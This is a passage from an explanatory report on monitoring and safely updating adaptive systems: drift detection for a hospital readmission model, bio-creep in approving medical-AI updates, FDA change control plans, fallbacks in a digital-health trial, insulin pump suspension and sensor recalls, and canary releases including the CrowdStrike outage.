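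Suppose a hospital withholds follow-up from 20 of 200 patients, chosen at random, and about 8 of the 20 return. Counting each return ten times gives an estimate that 80 of the 200 would return if none received follow-up. This estimate is right on average, but chance would typically shift it by about 22 in either direction. Statisticians call the method inverse propensity weighting, because each patient's weight is one divided by the probability of the care they received. Withholding follow-up from the 20 patients leads to about six avoidable returns to hospital.

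### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a hospital readmission model to compare ways of detecting that a model has become less accurate. The model predicts each patient's risk of readmission with and without a five-day follow-up appointment, and the clinician then decides whether to schedule one. Feng and colleagues also warn that performativity, in which predictions influence the outcomes they predict, can make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, an emergency department may be more likely to readmit a patient because the model earlier rated them as high-risk.

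They consider three criteria for an acceptable model:

- On average, the model's positive and negative predictions are right often enough. This is easy to explain, and it is how the hospital judged the model in the first place, but a fault in a small group of patients can disappear in the average.
- The predictions are right often enough within each of several groups chosen in advance. This can reveal a fault in one group, but the hospital needs more data to set a standard for each group, and running several tests at once calls for stricter alarm limits.
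- The predicted risks are not over-confident for any kind of patient. A predicted risk above 50% shouldn't exceed the true risk by more than a small tolerance, and a predicted risk below 50% shouldn't fall short of it by more than that. This is the strictest criterion, and an alarm may only mean that the model was over-confident from the start.

Each criterion has its own version of the CUSUM test described earlier. The test for the third might, for example, use a tolerance of 2 percentage points. If a patient with a predicted risk of 80% stays well, the score rises by 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. If the patient returns, it falls by 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. On average, the score falls by 0.02 per patient while the true risk is 80%. If the true risk drops to 60%, the score rises by an average of 0.18 per patient and eventually sets off the alarm.

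Each of the three criteria can be tested with data from ordinary practice, where clinicians choose the care, or from a trial that assigns care at random with known probabilities, which makes six procedures. For the first two criteria, the test has to weight patients as in the example above. With data from ordinary practice, this weighting requires a preliminary period to learn how clinicians choose, and it works only if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each option. That condition is less likely to hold when the model is more accurate, because clinicians have less reason to depart from its advice.

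The third criterion needs no weights because it compares the prediction for the care a patient received with what happened to that patient. In ordinary practice, all three criteria also require the records to include everything that influences both the clinician's choice and the patient's risk. If a nurse arranges appointments for patients who look frail and nobody records frailty, the results can be misleading.

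Feng and colleagues tested the procedures on simulated patients. After the 500th patient, they moved true risks 10 or 20 percentage points towards 50%, which made the model's predictions too extreme. The change affected either patients with follow-up or patients without it, and it covered all of them, a group that the tests tracked, or a group that the tests did not track. Combining these options gave twelve settings. All the procedures had alarm limits meant to keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% over 4,000 patients.

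The third criterion was consistently the best of the six procedures at detecting the fault, and its lead tended to be larger when the fault was smaller or affected fewer patients. Which of the first two criteria did better depended on how widespread the fault was and whether it fell within a tracked group. A seventh procedure ignored performativity. It was the fastest when the fault affected everyone, because the follow-up appointments had already made the model look bad before the fault occurred, but it was among the slowest in some other settings.

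Randomisation sped up detection only in some cases. If follow-up would lower a patient's predicted risk by 50 points, the simulated clinicians arranged it 95% of the time in ordinary practice and 73% of the time in the randomised trial, so the trial provided more exceptions to learn from. This sped up detection when the fault affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the fault affected patients without follow-up, who were more numerous in ordinary practice. The third criterion worked about equally well with either kind of data. Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital could reasonably use that criterion with ordinary records, without the trial or the preliminary period.

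That seems sensible, though the third criterion had an advantage because over-confidence was the fault they simulated. However, their alarm limits made the tests of the other two criteria more sensitive than usual. They also assumed that the preliminary period had revealed the clinicians' habits almost perfectly.

### Monitoring only the patients who got standard care

An earlier proposal avoids the weights in another way. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) starts with TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Its alerts lead doctors to order antibiotics sooner, and how doctors respond to an alert depends on their experience with earlier ones. A hospital could check the predictions using only patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment altered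 their outcomes. But those patients are mostly low-risk, and the mix of patients in this group changes as doctors' trust in the system changes.

In the readmission example, suppose clinicians at first arrange follow-up for half the flagged patients. Of the 900 patients left without it, 80 (8.9%) return. Later, clinicians trust the model more and arrange follow-up for 90% of flagged patients. Of the 820 patients now left without it, 48 (5.9%) return. The readmission rate among patients without follow-up has fallen by a third, although no patient's underlying risk has changed.

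The proposal is to monitor conditional performance, which here means the share of patients with the same predicted risk who return. Among flagged patients without follow-up, that share is 40% both before and after the hospital's trust in the model increases. But the number of these patients falls from 100 to 20, and a hospital that trusted its model completely would have none to check. With only 20, a real fault would take about five times as long to detect.

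The method is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and the same values of any other tracked factors, the choice of care is unrelated to how the patient would fare without extra care. The second is that any bias caused by doctors using unrecorded information stays constant. Suppose doctors select the frailest patients for follow-up, so that only 30% of the remaining patients with a predicted risk of 40% return. If that 10-point gap never changes, a rise from 30% to 35% still indicates that the true risk has risen by 5 points. If doctors get a new blood test for frailty, the gap may widen, and the monitor could miss a real fault or raise a false alarm.

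Feng and colleagues also applied the method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A fixed version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they continually retrained remained accurate. They stress that the data used to update a model must be separate from the data used to monitor it.

### Small losses that add up

As with vaccines, people normally investigate an alarm and decide what to change. If the system makes that decision itself and updates often, it can get worse even if every update passes a test.

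Regulators know the problem from drug trials, where a new drug may win approval by being "non-inferior" to an existing one, meaning worse by no more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, quality can decline step by step, which is called *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether this could happen to medical software. Software is more exposed than drugs because makers can change it quickly and cheaply.

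They judge a diagnostic model by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update is acceptable if it improves one of these and lowers the other by no more than 5 percentage points. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each is acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After ten updates that alternate this way, both measures are down by 6.25 points, more than the rule allows in a single update. Similarly, if the pesticide distributor accepted any new setting that raised poisonings by no more than 5% from the previous one, fifteen changes could double them.

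Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies. One approves everything and another approves nothing. Two compare each candidate with a single earlier version, either the original or the latest. The last two compare it with every version approved so far and limit how often bad updates are approved. One caps the expected number of bad approvals within any 15 rounds of proposals. The other relaxes its limit whenever a new version proves clearly better, so that a maker with a good record can update faster.

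| Policy | Final sensitivity, proposals keep getting worse | Final sensitivity, proposals improve and worsen by turns | Average sensitivity, proposals improve greatly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
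| Cap bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Cap, relaxed after improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Comparing each proposal with the latest version allowed bio-creep when proposals kept getting worse, and sensitivity fell by about 7 points. Comparing with the original prevented that but failed in the second scenario, because a model that had become much better than the original could lose most of its gains and still pass. The two capped policies did well in both scenarios. When every proposal was a big improvement, their extra caution lowered average sensitivity by 2 to 4 points, which seems acceptable for a medical device.

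The guarantees depend on stable conditions. In one simulation, each proposed model was worse than the current one on average but looked better at certain times. The policy that caps bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the model that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops policies for data that shift over time. The 2019 policies also assume that the test data represent the patients fairly, which performativity can also undermine. In the readmission records, 60 correct warnings would count as errors for any version that gave them. Feng and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that an automatic policy handle updates from month to month and human experts do a full review every couple of years.

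### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The 2019 study responded to an FDA proposal that has since become policy. The agency had traditionally authorised only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each significant change separately. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes future changes in its first application and can later make them without applying again. The FDA published guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

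The first part of a plan describes the modifications, the second sets out how the maker will develop and test each one and what results it must achieve, and the third assesses the benefits and risks. A plan doesn't cover new uses of the device. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a plan isn't "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

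Fibresolve is one device that has changed under such a plan. It reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, and the FDA authorised it in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, and was written by a team that includes staff of the device's maker, IMVARIA. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first if that information is missing.

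The comparison ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so the new version correctly classified three more patients with the disease and three more without it. Chance could explain gains that small. But the plan required only that the new version be no more than 10 points worse, and it passed easily, since the margin of error for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1.

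If each future version had only to come within 10 points of the last, performance could decline gradually over successive updates, a problem called bio-creep. The plan limits this by also requiring each update to meet the original device's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity could still fall from the first version's 41% to just above 30%, a drop of about a quarter. Testing every update on the same 300 patients would add another risk, because developers could gradually tune the software to those patients. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each proposed update only on data that arrive after the proposal.

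Fibresolve's update was also not the kind of correction described in this report's pesticide example. Its makers trained the new part on the same group of patients as the first version, so nothing that happened to patients after the device went on sale prompted or shaped the change. People designed and tested the update and decided that it had passed. The plan removed only the need for a new application to the FDA.

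That seems to be typical. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that makers generally lock them after authorisation. Even a change within an approved plan needs controlled validation. The paper also reports that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because makers don't have to report one. So although an approved plan speeds up the revision of a faulty device, somebody still has to discover the fault.

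The European Union is moving in a similar direction. Its AI Act lets makers define future changes at the first assessment and make them without a second one, and a proposed reform would bring such plans into its law on medical devices. One objection, raised in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, is that makers of innovative devices often can't foresee what they will need to change. Corrections for unexpected harm are especially hard to describe in advance. In the United States, the question of how to regulate changes after release is open again for generative AI, which may adjust continuously. The FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI in August 2026, but it sets no policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

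### Backup rules for algorithms that learn during a trial

Some health apps change their own behaviour without someone approving each step. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, which reminds people to look after their teeth. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm decided whether to prompt each of 79 participants. A connected toothbrush measured how well they brushed, and every Sunday the algorithm used the results to update its estimates of when prompts help.

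The researchers had to register the algorithm before the trial, so they fixed its rules for updating and let only the estimates change. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) explains that unplanned manual changes would make it hard to say afterwards what the trial had tested.

Oralytics also avoids the readmission model's problem. It uses a weighted lottery with known odds to decide whether to send each prompt, so similar people at similar moments sometimes get one and sometimes don't. To check whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues reran the trial 500 times in simulations where prompts made no difference in a given situation. Two of the patterns they highlight were very unlikely to be due to chance. The first was that prompts helped in the evening if a person had brushed poorly, received few prompts and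 not opened the app the day before. The second was that prompts didn't help in the morning if the person already brushed well and had used the app. The simulations did produce patterns similar to a third one by chance, even though it looked just as much like learning.

When the software breaks down, its designers don't have time to agree on a response. The team therefore chose three *fallback methods* in advance. These are backup procedures that start automatically when a fault occurs, and all three were used.

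| Fault | Occasions | Participants affected | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The algorithm's server went down | 2, each over two days | 23 and 24 | The phone follows the last schedule it received, which covers up to 70 days |
| The algorithm could not read its database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | Each prompt has a 50% chance |
| Data from the app were missing or unreadable | 2, over six days and two days | 1 each time | The update leaves those data out |

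Fallback methods keep a system running, but people still make the repairs. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers restarted the Oralytics server but never found the cause of the database failures. In MiWaves, a trial with 122 young adults that aimed to reduce cannabis use, staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day, but the algorithm's list still included them, and it assigned some people prompts meant for others. Engineers fixed this within a day. In Oralytics, some phones received blank schedules because another part of the software ran before the algorithm had finished. The algorithm was working correctly, and staff spotted the problem.

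Logs can also lose the data behind a decision. In HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, step counts sometimes arrived late, so the algorithm used estimates. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, and Ghosh and colleagues could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made some of its decisions. The pesticide distributor would have this problem constantly, because clinics keep adding late cases to earlier weeks' counts. It should keep a copy of the counts as they stood at each decision.

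The Oralytics fallbacks, an old schedule or a coin toss, are good enough for a day or two because a badly timed reminder to brush does almost no harm. If the distributor lost its connection to the clinics and kept following its last schedule, it would be spraying without any information about harm. It should probably hold new deliveries until the reports resume, with an exception that people have agreed beforehand for places where a missed delivery would itself endanger lives.

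## Insulin pumps that adjust and suspend their own doses

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to live because their bodies make little or none, but too much can push their blood glucose so low that they have a seizure or lose consciousness. An automated pump changes the dose every few minutes without anyone approving each change, and it can stop the insulin altogether while the wearer sleeps. Six such systems are in approved clinical use, according to the 2025 review *Closed-loop therapy*.

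The usual target is a glucose level between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Researchers judge a system mainly by its *time in range*, the share of the day that the wearer's glucose stays within those limits.

### From the sensor to the dose

A sensor on the arm or abdomen measures glucose in the fluid around the cells. Its readings can lag as much as 15 minutes behind a finger-prick blood test, according to WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). The controller uses the readings to forecast glucose, typically 30 minutes ahead, and increases, reduces or stops insulin delivery. It usually repeats this every five minutes.

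Insulin is slower than the sensor. A rapid-acting dose takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and goes on working for about four hours or longer. A pump that ignored this would dose for a high reading, find glucose still high five minutes later and dose again. It therefore keeps a running estimate of *active insulin*, the insulin it has delivered that has not yet taken effect. If each dose works evenly over four hours, the estimate is

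active insulin = sum of dose × (1 − age in hours / 4)

over all doses from the last four hours. Two units from an hour ago and one unit from three hours ago leave 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 units.

The pump can't measure how much insulin is still active in the body, so it calculates the amount from its own log. In 2026 Insulet issued a correction covering about 7 million of its Omnipod pumps because some had a torn tube that could leak insulin onto the skin. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports 24 serious adverse events. A controller would presumably count the leaked insulin as active and hold back doses that the wearer needed.

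### A falling reading at night

The first pumps with automatic suspension stopped insulin only once the sensor showed low glucose. That makes a low less severe but doesn't prevent it, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011). Pumps with predictive suspension act on a forecast. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, one such pump, the MiniMed 640G, stops insulin when the sensor reading is no more than 70 mg/dL above a low limit set by the wearer and the forecast for 30 minutes later is no more than 20 mg/dL above that limit. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the reading must be 130 or lower and the forecast 80 or lower.

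Suppose the wearer is asleep after taking too much insulin for dinner. The pump normally delivers 1 unit an hour, which exactly offsets the glucose the liver releases. Each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and works evenly over four hours. One surplus unit from dinner is still lowering glucose by 1 mg/dL a minute. The sensor lags by ten minutes, so it shows 110 when true glucose is 100. The forecast is 80, so the pump stops delivering insulin.

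At that moment 3 units are active, 2 from the normal supply and 1 from dinner, and the pump can't withdraw any of them. It can only leave out insulin that would have acted later. After t hours, stopping has spared the wearer t²/8 units of insulin action, so glucose is higher by

50 × t²/8 mg/dL

That is less than 2 mg/dL after half an hour, about 6 after an hour and 25 after two hours. The table shows true glucose, assuming the wearer sleeps through the alarm and each suspension lasts two hours.

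| Minutes after the forecast | Pump never stops | Pump stops when the sensor shows 60 | Pump stops on the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 72 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| 120 | 50 | 59 | 75 |
| 240 | 50 | 104 | 125 |

Stopping insulin when the pump forecasts low glucose, instead of waiting for a low reading, cuts the time below 70 mg/dL from about 127 minutes to 76 but hardly changes the lowest level reached. To keep the wearer above 70, the pump would have had to stop almost an hour before the forecast, when glucose was well inside the normal range and only the estimate of active insulin could have shown that a low was coming.

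To raise low glucose quickly, the wearer has to eat sugar. Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, observed ten adults in hospital for 20 hours. Their pumps suspended insulin 59 times. Five of the suspensions involved low glucose, and seven involved rescue sugar, typically 9 grams instead of the recommended 15 to 20. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the other suspensions prevented low glucose and how many were unnecessary.

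Suspending insulin also has a delayed effect. Two hours without insulin leaves out 2 units, which eventually raises glucose by 100 mg/dL. The sleeper in the example would end up at 150. If the forecast was wrong and glucose would have stayed at 120, it would climb to 220. Some software, such as Tandem's Basal-IQ, can therefore resume delivery as soon as glucose starts to rise, according to *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*. In the example, delivery would resume after about an hour, when the sensor showed a rise, and the sleeper would end up at 100.

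### Trials of suspension and full automation

An early randomised trial tested predictive suspension over 42 nights in 127 people aged four and over, with the algorithm running on a bedside laptop. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports that among participants over 14, sensor readings fell below 60 on 21% of nights with the algorithm and 33% without it. High morning glucose was more common with the algorithm, as expected from the arithmetic above. Glucose was above 180 after 27% of nights with the algorithm and 21% without it, and among 11- to 14-year-olds the figures were 42% and 32%. No participant had a serious adverse event.

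*Utility and precision evidence of technology* reviewed 11 studies of automatic suspension, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in all. Device manufacturers funded five of the studies and gave equipment or other support to three more. Their involvement is a reason for some caution, although sensor readings leave less room for bias in a device's favour than a doctor's opinion would.

Later systems also raise the dose when glucose is high. In a six-month trial that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, 168 people aged 14 and over used either Tandem's Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without that automation. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the other group. Every participant completed the trial.

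More recent evidence supports this. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found a gain of 11.75 points, with a margin of error from 9.54 to 13.97. Daytime lows did not fall significantly, so most of the gain must have come from less time at high glucose. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, Breton and Kovatchev (2021) followed 9,451 users who had kept uploading data for a year, and the typical user had the automation running 94.2% of the time.

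Automated delivery may increase the risk of ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acids called ketones, which the body produces when it lacks insulin and burns fat instead. In six trials with 519 children and adolescents, seven of the eight cases occurred with automated delivery, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*. The estimated rate was 2.24 times as high with automated delivery, with a margin of error from 1.13 to 4.42. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* attributes the cases in its trials to failed tubing or incorrect use rather than the algorithms. That may well be right, but pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so any interruption becomes dangerous within hours.

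### Systems that need no meal announcements

Most automated pumps still need the wearer to announce meals. Glucose from food can arrive faster than insulin works, so the dose has to begin before the sensor shows a rise. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms that detect or compensate for unannounced meals. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. The median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of the meals it reported were real. For someone who eats three times a day, an algorithm with those rates would miss a meal about every three days and dose for a meal that wasn't eaten about every five. Much of the evidence comes from simulations.

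Results in people are promising but mostly come from small studies. Bellini (*Diabetes Dialogue*, October 2026) discussed the first human trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm, in 24 adults over three periods of three weeks. The trial suggests that the algorithm may meet glucose targets even when users don't announce meals. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a camp study of an open-source system in which 16 adolescents averaged 80% to 83% time in range whether they entered carbohydrates, only announced meals or did neither. Each condition lasted only three days.

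The approach also helped a much sicker group, 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. A fully automated system called CamAPS HX kept their glucose in the target range 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% under conventional treatment. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* notes that the only episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running.

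The largest dataset comes from Medtronic, the pump's manufacturer. *Study showed MiniMed™ 780G system achieved ADA-recommended time-in-range goals* (2026) examined days on which users took no mealtime doses, a use the company hasn't approved. Time in range was 76.3% for 12,723 people with the recommended settings and 69.3% for 41,830 with other settings. One recommended setting makes the pump treat insulin as active for only two hours, so it counts less of each earlier dose as still active and gives more insulin. But people chose their own settings, and those who followed the recommendations may have managed their diabetes better in other ways.

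As of October 2026, a new consensus framework defines what a fully closed-loop system must achieve, according to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*.

### Abbott's faulty sensors

On 24 November 2025 Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could show glucose as lower than it was. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line, and Healthcare Brew's *Recall Roundup* (2026) gives the cause as carbon build-up. Abbott said that about 3 million sensors in the United States were affected, roughly half of them already used or expired. Worldwide, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault. Of these, 57 of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States.

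By 7 January 2026, reported serious injuries had risen to 860 and deaths were still at seven, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Some of the added reports may concern injuries from before the announcement, since publicity also brought in late reports about RotaShield and Vioxx. Abbott didn't say how many sensors were affected worldwide, so an injury rate can't be calculated from these counts.

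The FDA's notice describes harm through people's own decisions, such as skipping insulin or eating sugar they didn't need, but the fault could also cause harm through automated pumps. In New Zealand, Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* warned that falsely low glucose readings could make Ypso pumps running CamAPS software cut insulin. It also mentioned reports of patients in intensive care with ketoacidosis, but didn't say how many of them used such a pump. Neither Abbott's figures nor the FDA's separate pump users from other people, and nobody has published how often the fault caused harm through automated pumps.

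Swedish radio reported on 18 September 2025 that a nurse had notified the regulator about a glucose sensor whose falsely low readings had led a patient to eat sugar. Four days later the regulator published Abbott's notice withdrawing Libre 3 Plus sensors, probably over the same fault. DiabetologNytt's *Att ha för hög tilltro till teknik kan vara farligt i sig* includes both items. The American announcement did not come until two months later.

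On 28 November, *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025), from New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, told clinicians that they did not need to contact patients because a message had gone out through the sensor's app. According to Pinnacle Health, not all users received or understood the early warnings, and suppliers probably sent out some faulty sensors after the recall. Health services eventually contacted about 1,800 users. *Connected devices lead Medsafe to rethink safety alerts* (McBeth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Chris James of Medsafe asked how many people dismiss such alerts without looking at them.

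### How a false low makes a correct controller do harm

A controller adjusts insulin to bring the sensor's reading to the target, even if the reading is wrong. If a sensor always reads 80 mg/dL too low and the target is 110, even a perfectly designed controller will hold true glucose at 190, and its records will show excellent control. If the sensor is stuck at 60, the controller will keep withholding insulin. Eight hours without insulin would raise a sleeper's glucose from 120 to about 420, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example.

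A maximum dose protects against false high readings, which led Abbott to recall some other Libre 3 sensors in 2024. It doesn't help with a false low, because the harm comes from giving no insulin. A limit on how long the pump may withhold insulin would help. Some earlier suspension systems resumed after at most two hours, which would leave the sleeper at 220, provided the pump did not immediately stop again.

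Plausibility checks can catch some faults. After two hours without insulin, the sleeper's glucose should have risen by about 25 mg/dL, so a reading that hasn't moved is suspicious. But exercise earlier in the day could also explain it. A pump that rejected low readings too readily would also be dangerous, because a real low that lasts two to four hours may cause a seizure. A finger-prick test usually shows whether the reading is right, because the meter doesn't share the sensor's fault, but somebody has to be awake to do it.

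Another safeguard is to return to a fixed rate of insulin delivery. CamAPS, which runs on a phone, can revert to the pump's pre-set rate, according to Pharmaco's *Field Safety Notice* about phone compatibility. When Tandem's Control-IQ+ software misread glucose trends across gaps in the data, the remedy in the FDA record was also to switch the automation off and run the programmed rate. This works well when data is missing or a fault is known, but a false reading that looks normal won't trigger the switch.

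Alarms can make a false low reading worse, because a low-glucose alarm prompts the wearer to eat sugar. One woman quoted in *Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience* kept getting "urgently low" alerts but didn't feel low, and her finger-prick test showed 400. She had lived with diabetes for about 20 years, but a newly diagnosed child might not have noticed the mismatch.

The safety mechanism can also fail by itself. Some Tandem Mobi pumps detect blockages that don't exist and stop delivering insulin until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. As of 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with this fault, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), more injuries than were associated with Abbott's sensors by January. Stopping insulin is a treatment decision with its own risks, so a pump designed to stop at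 any sign of a problem will hurt people.

### Why automation works for insulin

Despite these failures, the trials leave little doubt that most users are better off with automation. Much of the reason is that insulin pumps don't face the hardest parts of the pesticide problem. Insulin is already known to lower glucose, so attribution is mostly settled before the pump is switched on. The sensor takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, and feedback latency is minutes for the sensor and hours for the dose. The pump also treats one person, who receives both the benefit and the risk, can agree to use it and can check its readings with a finger-prick test.

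The pump can also return to a tested setting, the programmed rate that the wearer and a doctor chose for that person, which keeps insulin flowing. The pesticide distributor has no equivalent unless someone has already shown that last year's product and dose were safe.

These advantages don't help a pump detect that its sensor came from a bad production line. Abbott learned of the false lows from users' reports, according to its *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*. Pumps that upload their data could provide an earlier signal of harm. If pumps with sensors from one batch suspended insulin twice as often as those with sensors from other batches, the manufacturer would have a reason to test that batch at once. It would still need finger-prick results to tell whether the sensors were wrong or their wearers really had low glucose more often.

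## Automatic rollback of software and AI model updates

Software companies can release every update in stages, running the old version beside the new one for comparison. Because feedback often arrives within minutes and the old version is still available, a program can decide without human input whether to continue the release or roll it back.

### How Google and Netflix test an update

Kayenta, a free tool that Google and Netflix released in April 2018, automates this comparison. Large services consist of many small programs, which makes faults hard to find, as SiliconANGLE (2018) explained at the time. Engineers call the new version the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe the procedure:

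1. The company sends a small share of its traffic, for example 1%, to two new groups of servers, typically three in each. One group runs the new version (the canary) and the other runs the current version (the baseline).
2. Kayenta collects measurements from both groups, such as error rates and processor use. The owner of the service chooses which ones.
3. A statistical test compares the two groups on each measurement, and Kayenta combines the results into a score from 0 to 100.
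4. A high score widens the release and a low score triggers a rollback. A score in between can go to a person for approval.

The baseline is a comparison group. Both groups run at the same time, so a surge of visitors affects both. Both use newly started servers, because these may behave differently from servers that have been running for weeks.

The standard test flags a measurement only when the data give 98% confidence that the difference is larger than a quarter of its estimated size, according to *How canary judgment works*, the manual for Spinnaker, the release software that works with Kayenta. If the canary seems 40 milliseconds slower, for example, the whole 98% confidence interval must lie above 10 milliseconds, so an interval from 5 to 75 would not count. A canary with erratic readings can therefore pass even when it is noticeably slower, and in one of the manual's examples a 23%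 slowdown passes.

Suppose the owner gives errors a weight of 60 and speed a weight of 40. If four of five error measurements pass, the error group scores 80. If all the speed measurements pass, the speed group scores 100. The total is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 88, which might send the release to a person for review. The owner can also mark a measurement as critical, so that a large enough fault in it sets the total to zero.

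Software usually has enough traffic for a small first stage to reveal a fault. If a service handles 10,000 requests a second and normally fails on one in 1,000, a canary that receives 1% of the requests should have 6 failures a minute. A fault might double that to 12. The CUSUM test described earlier, with a threshold that keeps false alarms at least two months apart on average, would detect the fault in about five minutes, after 30 extra failures. If the rollback takes another ten minutes, the fault causes another 60 failures.

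If the update were released to everyone at once, detection would take seconds, but about 6,000 extra requests would fail during the rollback. Starting with a small release therefore prevents about 98% of the damage. It prevented only about half in the pesticide example, because detection took 60 weeks.

The navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Packt, which is a large share for such a simple method.

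### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. In 2024 it released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. But it updated its files of detection rules more often and sent them to all customers at once.

CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file crashed about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft figures reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024).

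CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file that required a comparison with a 21st item of data when the program supplied only 20. Reading past the end of the list crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had relied partly on the record of four earlier files that caused no trouble, but those files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. The tests before release didn't make the program read it either.

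Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for the rest, because CrowdStrike's program loads early in start-up and a computer could crash again before it downloaded the correction. Someone had to repair each machine by hand unless the organisation's administrators could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says the company introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of its Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, a level within the normal weekly variation.

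If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of computers first and waited for results, it might have crashed 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Detecting the harm would still have required some care, because a crashed computer stops sending measurements. By default, Spinnaker leaves measurements without data out of the score, but it fails the canary if at least half of all measurements are missing. Another setting replaces missing values with zero, which makes sense for error counts on a healthy machine but would make a group of crashed computers look free of errors.

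CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, waits after each one, and rolls the files back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install them.

### Knight Capital's rollback of the wrong code

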